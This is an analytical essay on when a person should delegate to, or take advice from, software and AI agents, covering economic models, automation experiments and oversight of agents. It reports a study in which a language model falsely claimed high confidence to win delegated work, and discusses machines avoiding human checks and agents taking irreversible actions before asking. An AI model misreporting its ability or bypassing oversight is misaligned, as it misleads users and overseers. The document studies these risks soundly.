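If the doctor asks for advice, she can't take exact figures at face value. With a bias of 0.1, the software would report 0.6 when the need was 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, so the software would do better to report 0.7, and the exact figures would soon mean nothing. Vague reports can still work. The best arrangement is for the software to report "low" when the need is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The doctor then gives the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the need is exactly 0.3, the software's target dose is 0.4, which is equally far from both. The low dose is closer to the target when the need is below 0.3, and the high dose is closer when it is above, so the software has no reason to misreport.

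In general, the number of usable reports, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The doctor's loss from taking advice is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is what the doctor would lose if the reports divided the scale into N equal ranges. The bias makes the ranges unequal, and the second term is the extra loss this causes.

| Bias | Usable reports | Loss if she delegates | Loss if she takes advice | Loss without advice |
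|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0065 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, the software gives the same report whatever the patient needs, so the doctor gains nothing by asking.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegation with this kind of advice and finds that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the dosing example, delegation is better whenever the advice contains any information, because with two or more reports the second term of the formula is at least b². Delegation remains better until the bias reaches about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12.

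The doctor's uncertainty matters as much as the bias. If she already knew that the need lay between 0.4 and 0.6, she could give 0.5 and lose only 0.003 on average. She would lose three times as much by delegating to software with a bias of 0.1. A small bias therefore justifies delegating only when the machine has much better information than the person.

She can also delegate within limits. Bengt Holmström, another economist, studied this in the late 1970s with a model in which the principal fixes the options from which the agent may choose. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the doctor lets the software set any dose up to 0.7. She then loses 0.054, less than she would by delegating fully or deciding alone. When the need is above 0.4, the cap holds the dose at 0.7, which is never more than 0.3 away from the need and usually closer. Without the cap, the dose would always be 0.3 too high. She can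 set the cap well only if she knows the direction of the software's bias.

Other economists have changed what the agent knows or controls. Dessein's agent is better informed from the start, but Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, let the expert decide what to find out. An expert learns things that matter to both parties if he can only advise, but only what matters to himself if he makes the decision, which favours advice. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, considers two activities that complement each other, and finds that the principal can get better advice about one by giving the agent control of the other. So a principal can delegate one decision and take advice on another.

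### What kind of adviser a machine is

Delegation does better than advice in these models because the adviser slants its reports to suit its own aims. If the software truthfully reported the exact dose needed, the doctor could give it and lose nothing, while delegation would still lose b². When an adviser truthfully tells a principal everything relevant, she can make the same choice the adviser would have made, or a better one, so advice is at least as good as delegation, apart from the time it takes.

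The advice also has to be detailed enough, because a truthful one-word alert can serve a patient worse than slightly biased software that sets the dose. If truthful software could report only "low" or "high", it would divide the scale at 0.5, and the doctor would lose 0.021, about twice the loss from delegating to software with a bias of 0.1. Three truthful reports would cut the loss to 0.009, slightly less than under delegation.

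Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build an adviser without aims, to which the truthful case would apply. Language models already in use may be different. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a company that buys a commercial model also gets value judgements that the vendor trained into it, which the company can't see or renegotiate. Park tested versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training meant to give it the vendor's values, using 20 business decisions with two options each. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. This is evidence that the model has a built-in bias about what to do, but not that it misreports facts to influence the decision.

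Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested something closer to misreporting in *The Confidence Game*. In their model, a user can do a task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent that may fail. Suppose success is worth 10 to her, the effort is equivalent to losing 4, and the fee is 1. Doing the task herself leaves her with 6, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent. The agent knows whether its chance is high or low and reports one or the other. It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails, and she learns how good it was only if she delegates. An agent that fails after a confident report may lose her trust and therefore the next fee.

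Some agents in the model always report honestly, while others report whatever earns them more. Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which the second kind always reports honestly. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so the agent could bluff without damaging its reputation. The risk of losing the next fee can make it bluff less often, but can't stop it altogether.

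The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They also gave it real mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chance of success. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points in it. Accuracy on answers that it reported with at least 90 per cent confidence fell from 87 per cent outside the game to 74 per cent in it.

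Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports from the first experiment would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71 per cent of that loss would remain, because many confident reports were false and she could not tell from the reports which ones.

The result comes from one language model playing against a formula, not a person, in a game that gave it a reason to bluff. The experiment shows that a model can distort its reports when it gains from being used, but not how often models do so in ordinary work. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could unintentionally create a similar motive. Where a vendor earns money each time its system does a task, it is worth testing for this distortion before relying on the system's reports of its own ability.

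Delegation does not fix this kind of bias either. In the dosing example, the doctor avoids misleading reports by letting the software choose, though the doses are then slightly high. But an agent that bluffs to get work gains more from a user who delegates everything, and she bears the loss when it fails. If the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success, for example, delegating leaves her with 4 on average, when she could have had 6 by doing the task herself. She would do better to judge the agent by its results on similar tasks, if she can get them from another source.

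### When the person is the biased one

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) studies the reverse case, in which an organisation has an algorithm and can either act on its prediction or pass the decision to a person. The person also sees the prediction and knows something the algorithm doesn't, but may want something different from the organisation.

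Xu's example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. A score above a certain threshold automatically triggers an investigation. For the other reports, a social worker looks at the score and the rest of the file and decides whether to investigate. The worker may notice things that aren't in any database, but he may also investigate too rarely because each investigation means more work for him.

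Suppose the agency counts a missed case of harm as a loss of 7 and a needless investigation as a loss of 3. It then wants an investigation whenever the chance of harm is above 30 per cent. The worker wants one only above 50 per cent, so the two disagree about every case in between. According to Xu, delegation strictly helps the agency only if the worker's information could lead him to either decision and the agency, knowing what he knew, would agree with him both times. In this example, his information must be able to move the estimated chance of harm from below 30 per cent to above 50 per cent, or the reverse.

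If a report has a score of 60 per cent and the agency investigates without asking the worker, its average loss is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. The table gives its loss if it passes the decision to one of three workers, who know different amounts. Each worker's information is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate.

| What the worker knows | Estimate after he uses it | What he does | Agency's average loss |
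|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 65% or 55% | Investigates either way | 1.2 |
| A moderate amount | 80% or 40% | Investigates at 80%, drops the case at 40% | 1.7 |
| A lot | 95% or 25% | Investigates at 95%, drops the case at 25% | 0.95 |

The moderately informed worker does the most damage. He knows enough to drop some cases but not enough to drop only those that the agency would drop too. If the law required a person to decide every case, the agency's loss would rise from 1.2 to 1.7. Xu proves that such situations exist whenever the person's preferences differ from the organisation's and his information is never conclusive, so requiring a human in the loop can lead to worse decisions.

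A more informative algorithm can also increase the agency's average loss. Suppose the chance of harm starts at 40 per cent, and the worker's information raises it to 70 per cent or lowers it to 10 per cent, equally often. The agency agrees with his decision in both cases, and its average loss is 0.8. Suppose he then gets an algorithm that scores half of these reports at 20 per cent and half at 60 per cent. When the score is 20 per cent, the information that would have raised the estimate to 70 per cent raises it only to 47 per cent, so he drops a case that the agency would want to investigate. The average loss rises to about 1.1, even if the agency can take over any case once it has seen the score.

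Xu suggests that conflicts like this could explain why people with algorithms sometimes do worse than the algorithm alone, as in a study of clinicians choosing antidepressants. That is plausible, but the model doesn't establish it, because it assumes that people combine evidence perfectly, and clinicians might misread the algorithm. The model also measures losses by the organisation's values. If the agency were wrong to investigate at 30 per cent, a worker who dropped some of those cases might be correcting its mistake.

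Xu applies the result to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Xu reads this as requiring that a person always decide, but oversight can also mean that a supervisor stops only cases with clear errors. This would give the agency some of the benefit of the worker's knowledge without letting him drop every case he would rather not investigate.

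### Delegating without knowing the machine's aims

Dessein's principal and Xu's agency know how far the other party's preferences differ from theirs. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues object in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) that nobody knows this about an AI system.

Suppose the doctor in the dosing example thinks the software's bias is 0.1 with a probability of 90 per cent and 1 with a probability of 10 per cent. The average bias is 0.19. If the bias were known to be 0.19, delegation would lose 0.036 and she should delegate. But her expected loss from delegating is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109, which is worse than deciding without advice. Almost all of that loss comes from the 10 per cent chance that the bias is 1, so an estimate of the software's average bias would mislead her.

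Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal would be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent. If the agent shares her values, she must totally trust its beliefs, meaning that whenever she learns it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. The condition is stricter if its values may differ from hers. Once she learns what the agent believes and wants, she must rank the options as it does. They conclude that people will rarely be justified in delegating everything to an AI system.

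Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Whether to delegate it depends on how well the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and what options are open to the agent, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob has better information because he learns one of the two values that are not in the box before deciding. If Alice let him decide and he shared her aims, he would leave the box closed whenever the remaining values were −5 and 3, and she would average 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less, and she doesn't know which. So he sometimes opens the box when he should leave it closed, and sometimes leaves it closed when he should open it. Her average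 is then 1.92, less than she gets on her own, so she should decide for herself. The paper's printed score for Bob doesn't match its own table of outcomes, but both lead to this conclusion.

Whether to delegate can also depend on which options each party can reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can reach only three boxes, while he can reach those three and two more, both good. A box drawn at random from hers brings her 0.67 on average if she opens only those worth opening, while one drawn from his would bring her 1.90. She would gain by delegating even if Bob charged a fee of 1. On a ward, software that can order a scan at another hospital may be worth using for the same reason. Greater reach can also do harm, because software that can run the pump can make mistakes that a program that only displays information cannot.

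Herrmann and colleagues add that a principal who faces the same kind of decision many times could learn by trial and error whether to delegate. They accept that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A hospital can try out software that schedules cleaning and drop it after a bad week, but it can't use trial and error to learn whether a program will make a fatal mistake once in 10,000 patients.

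### Acting unless someone objects

A machine may also act unless a person stops it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement in companies, which they call contingent delegation. The agent starts a project without approval, and the principal can reverse it later at a cost. If reversing it costs 50, she will accept a project worth 30 less to her than her favourite, but will reverse one worth 100 less.

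Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless her aims and the agent's conflict severely. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a reason, since an agent who fears being overruled may withhold information. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a more favourable view of vetoes with their model, the off-switch game. The models differ mainly in who knows what, since Dessein's agent knows more than the principal, while in the off-switch game the person knows whether the action is good and the machine is designed to satisfy the person's preferences but is unsure what they are.

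The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or give the person a chance to stop it. Suppose its action is worth +1 to the person with a probability of 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth −0.2 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, only good actions go ahead, so giving the person a chance to stop the machine is worth 0.6 on average. The machine therefore has an incentive to leave the off switch alone, but it would lose that incentive if it were certain that the action was good.

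People also make mistakes. If the person blocks 20 per cent of the good actions and allows 20 per cent of the bad ones, the check is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 2, or 0.32. That is still better than the alternatives, but switching off would be better if the person erred more than about 43 per cent of the time.

Checking becomes less useful as the machine improves. If the action is good with a probability of 0.9, acting at once is worth 0.7, while a check by the same person is worth only 0.68, because the person loses more by stopping good actions than they gain by stopping bad ones. A machine designed only to do what is best for the person would then do better to avoid the check if its estimate of 0.9 was right, but if the estimate was too high, it would be avoiding the person who could have corrected it.

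These figures assume that the person always looks. Suppose instead that the person judges perfectly but answers only 70 per cent of the time. If the action has a 0.6 probability of being good, a machine that waits for approval achieves 0.42 on average, and one that goes ahead unless stopped achieves 0.36. If the probability is 0.9, waiting achieves 0.63 and going ahead achieves 0.84. The better default depends on the action's expected value when nobody checks it.

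The simple game also leaves out the time spent checking, which, like the delay in waiting for a doctor, is harder to justify as the machine improves. If each check takes time worth 0.25, the person should let the more reliable action run unchecked, because even a perfect check would gain only 0.2 over acting at once.

That conclusion holds only when the possible harm is small. In the earlier example, where the action is good with a probability of 0.6, suppose a bad action costs 200 instead of 2. A perfect check is still worth 0.6, because it stops every bad action however harmful. A check by someone who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth about −15.5, far worse than switching the machine off. The check is worth having only if the person errs no more than about 0.7 per cent of the time.

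Some harm also cannot be undone, and an average per action does not show this. Suppose each action gains 1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that permanently closes the ward. The average gain per action is nearly 1, but the hospital can expect a total gain of only about 1,000, even if it planned to act a million times.

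## What happens when the machine fails: experiments on stages of automation

The off-switch calculations treat the person's error rate as fixed. Human-factors researchers suspect that it changes with the machine's share of the work, because people who hand over more of a task may get worse at noticing mistakes and at doing the task themselves. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) uses the term "lumberjack effect" for his rule of thumb that more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. This effect is directly relevant to whether machines should stop before selection.

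### Eighteen experiments in one ranking

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch, with Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two designs with different degrees of automation.

Onnasch and colleagues first ranked the designs within each experiment by stage and level, giving manual work rank 0. Some pairs of designs can't be ranked this way because stages and levels have no common unit. For example, we can't say whether fully automatic diagnosis is more or less automation than a rough diagnosis plus a short list of treatments. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

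They then ranked the designs, giving a higher rank to a design that did significantly better than another and the same rank to designs that didn't differ significantly. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, which a meta-analysis would normally average, so Onnasch and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs in which the more automated design did better, minus the number in which it did worse, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. If three designs do better as automation increases, tau is 1. If the most automated one beats the other two and those two tie, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

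| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 unchanged |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 1 better, 3 with little or no change |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 unchanged |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 2 higher, 4 unchanged |

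The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The fall in workload just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in situation awareness just meets it. Results after a breakdown vary widely. Three of the nine experiments have values of about −0.8 or lower, and the other six average −0.06.

Tau also doesn't measure how much worse people did. In an experiment with two designs, tau can only be +1, 0 or −1, and it is −1 whether the more automated design made people two seconds slower or made them crash. The method can miss real effects too, because it counts a difference as a tie if the experiment was too small to detect it.

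### The boundary before selection

Onnasch and colleagues also looked at six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action. Help with choosing was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The researchers concluded that the step from analysis to selection is a "critical boundary". On this account, people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation and so can take over when the machine stops. If the machine chooses, they lose practice that they are likely to need when it fails.

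This is the strongest experimental argument for keeping machines out of selection, but the −0.90 rests on two experiments. The other four, by Crocoll and Coury, Cummings and Mitchell, Rovira and colleagues, and Sarter and Schroeder, have no result for performance after a breakdown. The two that do are Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), with a tau of −1, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), with −0.82. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also wrote the meta-analysis. (The +0.68 has a smaller problem. The six values in the meta-analysis's own table average 0.74.)

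The drop in performance in the 2012 experiment also fits poorly with the proposed boundary, because it came one stage later. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system and had to find and repair faults. One group had an aid that named the fault, another had an aid that also recommended the repair, and a third had an aid that carried out the repair as well. After the aids broke down, performance suffered in the third group, which places the drop between recommending a repair and carrying it out.

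Onnasch and colleagues found the boundary by searching the data afterwards for anything that might explain the differences between experiments. They also checked several other factors, including the number of tasks people had to do at once and the design of the displays, and found no pattern. Such a search is a good way to find a hypothesis, but two experiments aren't enough to confirm it. The boundary may well be real, but the −0.90 doesn't establish it or measure the size of an effect.

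### When the machine is wrong but keeps going

"Failure" in these figures means that the automation stops completely and the person has to do the task by hand. A doctor can see when diagnostic software goes blank, but if it orders the wrong drug, nothing on the screen shows that the doctor should take over. Onnasch and colleagues counted cases in which people followed wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so those cases aren't included in the −0.34 or the −0.90.

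The number that made the boundary famous therefore omits some of the better evidence for it. In Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's 2001 experiment, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the command display.

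This is close to a direct comparison between a machine that informs and one that directs. The results probably differed because a pilot who has to think of a response may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving like one with ice on its tail, while a pilot who reads an instruction can simply follow it. But wrong information also did harm, so stopping the machine before it selected a response reduced the danger without removing it.

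Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated battlefield task, in which people chose which of their units should attack which enemy. When the automation was wrong, accuracy fell further with the aids that recommended choices than with the one that only supplied relevant information, though only where the automation was usually reliable. People have less reason to check an aid that is nearly always right than one that often fails, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous.

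Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment gives less support for drawing a boundary between the cognitive and action stages. Some participants accepted a false diagnosis without checking it properly, and this tendency did not depend on which of the three aids they had. All three aids supplied a diagnosis, so leaving the repair to a person may not help once a machine has diagnosed the fault.

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) studied 36 people who controlled a simulated robotic arm. One automated system recommended camera views and another controlled the arm's path, and the researchers varied the stage of each. As the automation moved to later stages, people did better and reported less workload, but their performance suffered severely when it failed. In some runs the path control failed, and in others the hazard avoidance did. Li and colleagues recommend a medium stage of automation as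 a compromise. The meta-analysis, published the same year with two of the same authors, casts doubt on any such recommendation, because each added step seemed to bring both more benefit and more risk.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which tau doesn't measure. Suppose that doctors who choose treatments with the help of diagnostic software get 20 in 1,000 wrong while the software is running, and that software that also orders the treatment cuts this to 15. When the software is down, doctors who are used to choosing treatments get 50 in 1,000 wrong, while those who are used to signing orders get 300 wrong. If the software is down for 1 per cent of patients, the average is about 20 errors per 1,000 with the diagnostic software and 18 with the software that also orders. If it is down for 5 per cent, the averages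 are about 22 and 29. They are equal when it is down for roughly 2 per cent.

If the figure of 300 were really 60, the software that orders would be the better choice unless it was down for a third of all patients. Both versions of the example give the same ranks, so the hospital can't tell from an average of −0.90 which one it faces.

People often handle a machine's first failure badly and later ones better, because after the first they expect another. Many experiments stage several failures in one session, which saves time and money but lets participants learn to expect them. A doctor whose software has worked for two years is more like a participant facing the first failure than one facing the fifth. None of the 18 experiments gave people practice with failures during training, although earlier research had found that such practice changes how people use an aid.

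### Losing track and losing skill

After a machine fails, a person can do badly because they have lost situation awareness or because they have lost skill. A doctor who has followed the patient only through the software, for example, may not know that the patient's blood pressure has been falling for an hour. Or the doctor may know this but be out of practice at deciding what to do.

The lumberjack effect mostly concerns the loss of situation awareness, and the evidence for it is uneven. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, people with more automation performed worse after it failed, but their situation awareness didn't measurably change. Endsley and Kaber (1999) found better awareness with more automation, while Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) found less awareness and worse performance after a breakdown, as the theory predicts. Part of the problem is that the experiments measured awareness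 in different ways. Some researchers paused the task and asked people about the current readings, some used questionnaires, and others inferred poor awareness from mistakes, which means they couldn't then use it to explain those mistakes.

Loss of skill is harder to study in this way. Onnasch and colleagues name it as one side of the trade-off, but none of their measures isolates it, and a laboratory session is too short for a trained person to forget much. Participants who had just learned the task may never have become good at doing it by hand, so a drop in their performance is weak evidence of how a surgeon with 20 years' practice would perform, either now or after five years with a machine.

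The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better displays or a few minutes' warning before the handover can help someone who has lost track of the patient. Neither restores a lost skill, because that takes regular practice by hand.

### Nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of the four, worse in another, and no different in two. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The other eight of the nine results behind the −0.34 therefore come from students.

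Jamieson and Skraaning work with full-scale nuclear control room simulators, in which the scenarios are long and several things go wrong at once. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed older studies from a research programme based at Halden in Norway. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when it needed help. The researchers expected to find operators who had lost track of the plant. They had experts examine 17 probable cases, but the expected decline in performance did not appear. The study was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, so it offers no clean comparison with less automation.

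Two experiments from 2002 tested computerised operating procedures, which help a crew work through the written steps for a given situation and can do some of the steps themselves. In the first, at a French simulator, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and the degree of automation had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. These results may not hold for operating crews, because the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and were not required to use the system.

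In the second experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning published in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), each licensed crew worked at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. The crew first tested the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, and one of them stuck open. A later disturbance and then an automatic shutdown each made the plant use the same valves again. Each time, the operators were supposed to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Workload and the handling of the stuck valve did not change significantly.

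The most important of several objections from Wickens and colleagues is that a plant valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. Working procedures might reasonably help people deal with a broken valve, and more assistance might help more. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to remove the procedures or make them recommend a wrong step.

Jamieson and Skraaning's case is stronger than this makes it sound, because the stuck valve also stopped the automation, which couldn't proceed until the conditions for its next step were met. They have since argued that serious accidents often happen this way, with the automation working as designed but receiving false data from a faulty sensor or encountering a situation its designers didn't foresee. A sudden, unexplained loss of the machine is easy to stage in a laboratory but accounts for only a small part of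 what goes wrong in aircraft and power plants. Even so, the automation in the experiment stalled and never gave bad advice, which is a different kind of failure.

The second objection is to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. This seems right. The ratings are useful, but a crew about to take over needs to know the current state of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning find it odd that Wickens and colleagues reject this measure when their own meta-analysis accepted indirect measures of awareness.

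Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference. In their response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their scepticism and reanalysed the data with two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The reanalysis answers much of the complaint about sample size, but it can't make up for the lack of data on routine performance, which is needed to assess a trade-off.

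The operators' opinions fit the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. As the procedures became more automated, crews reported more difficulty cooperating with them and keeping up. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserve more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the operators may have been unused to the system or disliked it. Either view could be right, and a power company introducing such a system would have to deal with the complaints in both cases.

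Another nuclear experiment found the opposite effect on awareness. Tao compared emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer-based form. With more automation, operators performed better and had less mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. All three results match the laboratory pattern, so the disagreement isn't simply between studies of students and studies of nuclear operators.

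On the fairest reading, automation's benefit in routine operation is well supported, while how much performance suffers after a failure depends on the task, the people and the kind of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning have good grounds for telling designers not to assume a universal law. But their crews never faced a bad recommendation from the software, so their results don't show that a hospital's doctors would cope with one.

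### A machine that only carries out the choice

The experiments provide the least evidence about the allocation in which a person decides and a machine acts. When researchers add automation at a later stage, they usually keep the automation of the earlier ones. They then compare a machine that diagnoses with one that diagnoses, chooses and perhaps executes, which leaves out a machine that only executes, such as an infusion pump delivering a dose the doctor worked out alone. If people do worse after the more automated machine fails, the cause could be the automated choice, the automated action, or how much they had handed over to the machine.

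*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compares automating every stage of a task with leaving only the last stage to a human. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they had to hold a course, watch lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found the target, picked the weapon and fired it. In the other, the computer did everything up to firing, and the pilot checked its choice and released the weapon. The pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they fired the weapon themselves, although Hancock had expected full automation to leave them more attention for their other tasks.

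One explanation is that the fully automatic system replaced a small job with a vaguer one. The pilots still had to watch the computer, because they knew they would have to report how many targets it had destroyed correctly, but at no point was their part done. This is a real drawback of supervising a machine, but it isn't evidence about taking over from one, because the pilots never had to and the trials lasted only six minutes. Pilots who fired were also consenting to the machine's choice, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, rather than giving a machine an order of their own.

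The system that ran the nuclear procedures may be closer to a machine that carries out people's decisions, because people had written its steps in advance. The crews could know what it was supposed to do next, which would make its progress easier to follow than that of a program that makes its own plan. This might help explain why the crews coped, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

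Mica Endsley and David Kaber's 1999 experiment is the main one to address the gap. They compared many ways of dividing a computer-based control task between a person and a computer, including some in which the person chose what to do and the computer only carried it out. Automating the execution improved performance most in normal conditions. But when the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had played no part in carrying out the task. People had better situation awareness when the choice of options was automated.

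In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a tau of almost zero for performance after a breakdown. Kendall's tau only measures whether performance rises or falls along a single ranking, and here the loss in performance depended on who carried out the task, which doesn't follow that ranking. A designer who looked only at the average would miss the finding that matters most for this allocation.

The participants were students doing a single task in a laboratory, so this result needs the same caution as the others. It does count against a simple argument for having machines carry out people's decisions, which is that a person who makes the choice stays ready to take over. A doctor who set the dose knows what the patient should be getting. But if the pump stops, someone has to set up a drip by hand and judge its rate, and choosing the dose gives no practice at either.

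## How much checking AI agents demand of people

An AI agent may read files, fill in forms and send messages within a few minutes, whereas an infusion pump does only one thing. Each of the agent's steps can go wrong in a different way, and the effort needed to catch the errors depends on what the person checks and when.

### Four points at which to check

Suppose a hospital wants to change its glove supplier. Software could compare three suppliers and recommend one, leaving the purchasing manager to make the switch. Or she could choose the supplier herself and have an agent make the switch. For each of 20 wards, the agent would cancel the old standing order, place a new one and tell the ward, for a total of 60 actions. She can check the machine's work at four points.

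| What she checks | When | What she needs to know | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and its grounds | Before she chooses | How to judge prices, quality and demand | A supplier that the software left out |
| The plan | Before the first action | How the ordering system works | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| Each action | As it happens | What this particular order should say | Harm that builds up over several actions |
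| The result | After the last action | What the finished orders should look like | Harm that nobody can undo |

If the machine only informs a person, the first check is enough. If the person decides and the agent acts, the person can use any of the other three checks. If the machine does everything, all four may be needed. When the machine directs and people act, the staff on each ward can check their own instructions, but none of them has enough information to judge the choice of supplier.

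Developers who use coding agents already spread their effort in a similar way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that they oversee agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the output. The anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues recommend puts more weight on setting limits and reviewing the output.

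Checking each action separately can miss actions that are each allowed but add up to something forbidden, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with. For example, an agent with permission to read ward records and email suppliers could send a company the names of patients with latex allergies. A check can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent asks the user only after it has done something irreversible.

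### Sixty actions

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the agent's actions has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independent of the others. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 per cent, so the manager faces about a 45 per cent chance of at least one error. If she takes ten seconds to approve each action, she spends ten minutes on all 60.

Those ten minutes are well spent only if she pays attention.

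| Share of errors she catches | Chance that at least one gets through | Minutes of approving per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 17 |
| 90% | 6% | 19 |
| 50% | 26% | 33 |
| 10% | 42% | 167 |

In the last row, she clicks as much as in the first but is hardly safer than if she had let the agent run. Ten seconds per action may also be too little, because she might have to look up a ward's old order to know that it needs large gloves. At 30 seconds per action, the approvals would take half an hour.

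Checking the result may be quicker. If the supplier accepts corrections until the delivery leaves, she can compare the 20 new orders with the 20 old ones at the end, which takes five minutes at 15 seconds per pair. This check wouldn't help with an email already sent to the wrong company.

She could also check at a few points along the way. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points made tasks 13.5 per cent faster than confirming only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. An early mistake can spoil the later work that depends on it, so finding it sooner leaves less to redo.

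### When checking means redoing the work

A single recommendation can take longer to check than 60 actions, depending on what it is based on. If the software recommends a supplier because its quote is the lowest, the manager can compare the three quotes in five minutes. But if the recommendation rests on a forecast of how many gloves each ward will use over the next three years, and the forecast includes a ward that is about to close, the final figure won't look odd. To find the mistake, she might have to go through the assumptions and build her own forecast, which could take three hours. In that time, at ten seconds per action, she could approve every action in 18 runs of the agent.

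If she has to redo the whole analysis, the software has given her a second opinion but saved her no time. She can often do less, for example by working out how far demand would have to fall before another supplier became cheaper. If it would have to fall by 40 per cent, one closed ward doesn't matter, and she can leave the forecast alone. But she has to know enough about purchasing to pick the assumption worth testing.

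*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes how people used a coding agent on tasks that contained a planted defect. They inspected the code, ran tests and sent follow-up instructions, but this did not show that they had examined the assumptions the code depended on. One participant ran the existing tests and, when they passed, took the solution to be correct. Another had the agent write the tests. Tests can pass without checking the faulty assumption, so to catch the defect, people had to work out what could fail, produce evidence that would expose it, and interpret that evidence correctly.

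Advice is easy to check when it rests on a few facts that are easy to look up, as with the three quotes. When it rests on a long analysis, checking one piece of advice can take longer than checking a long series of simple actions.

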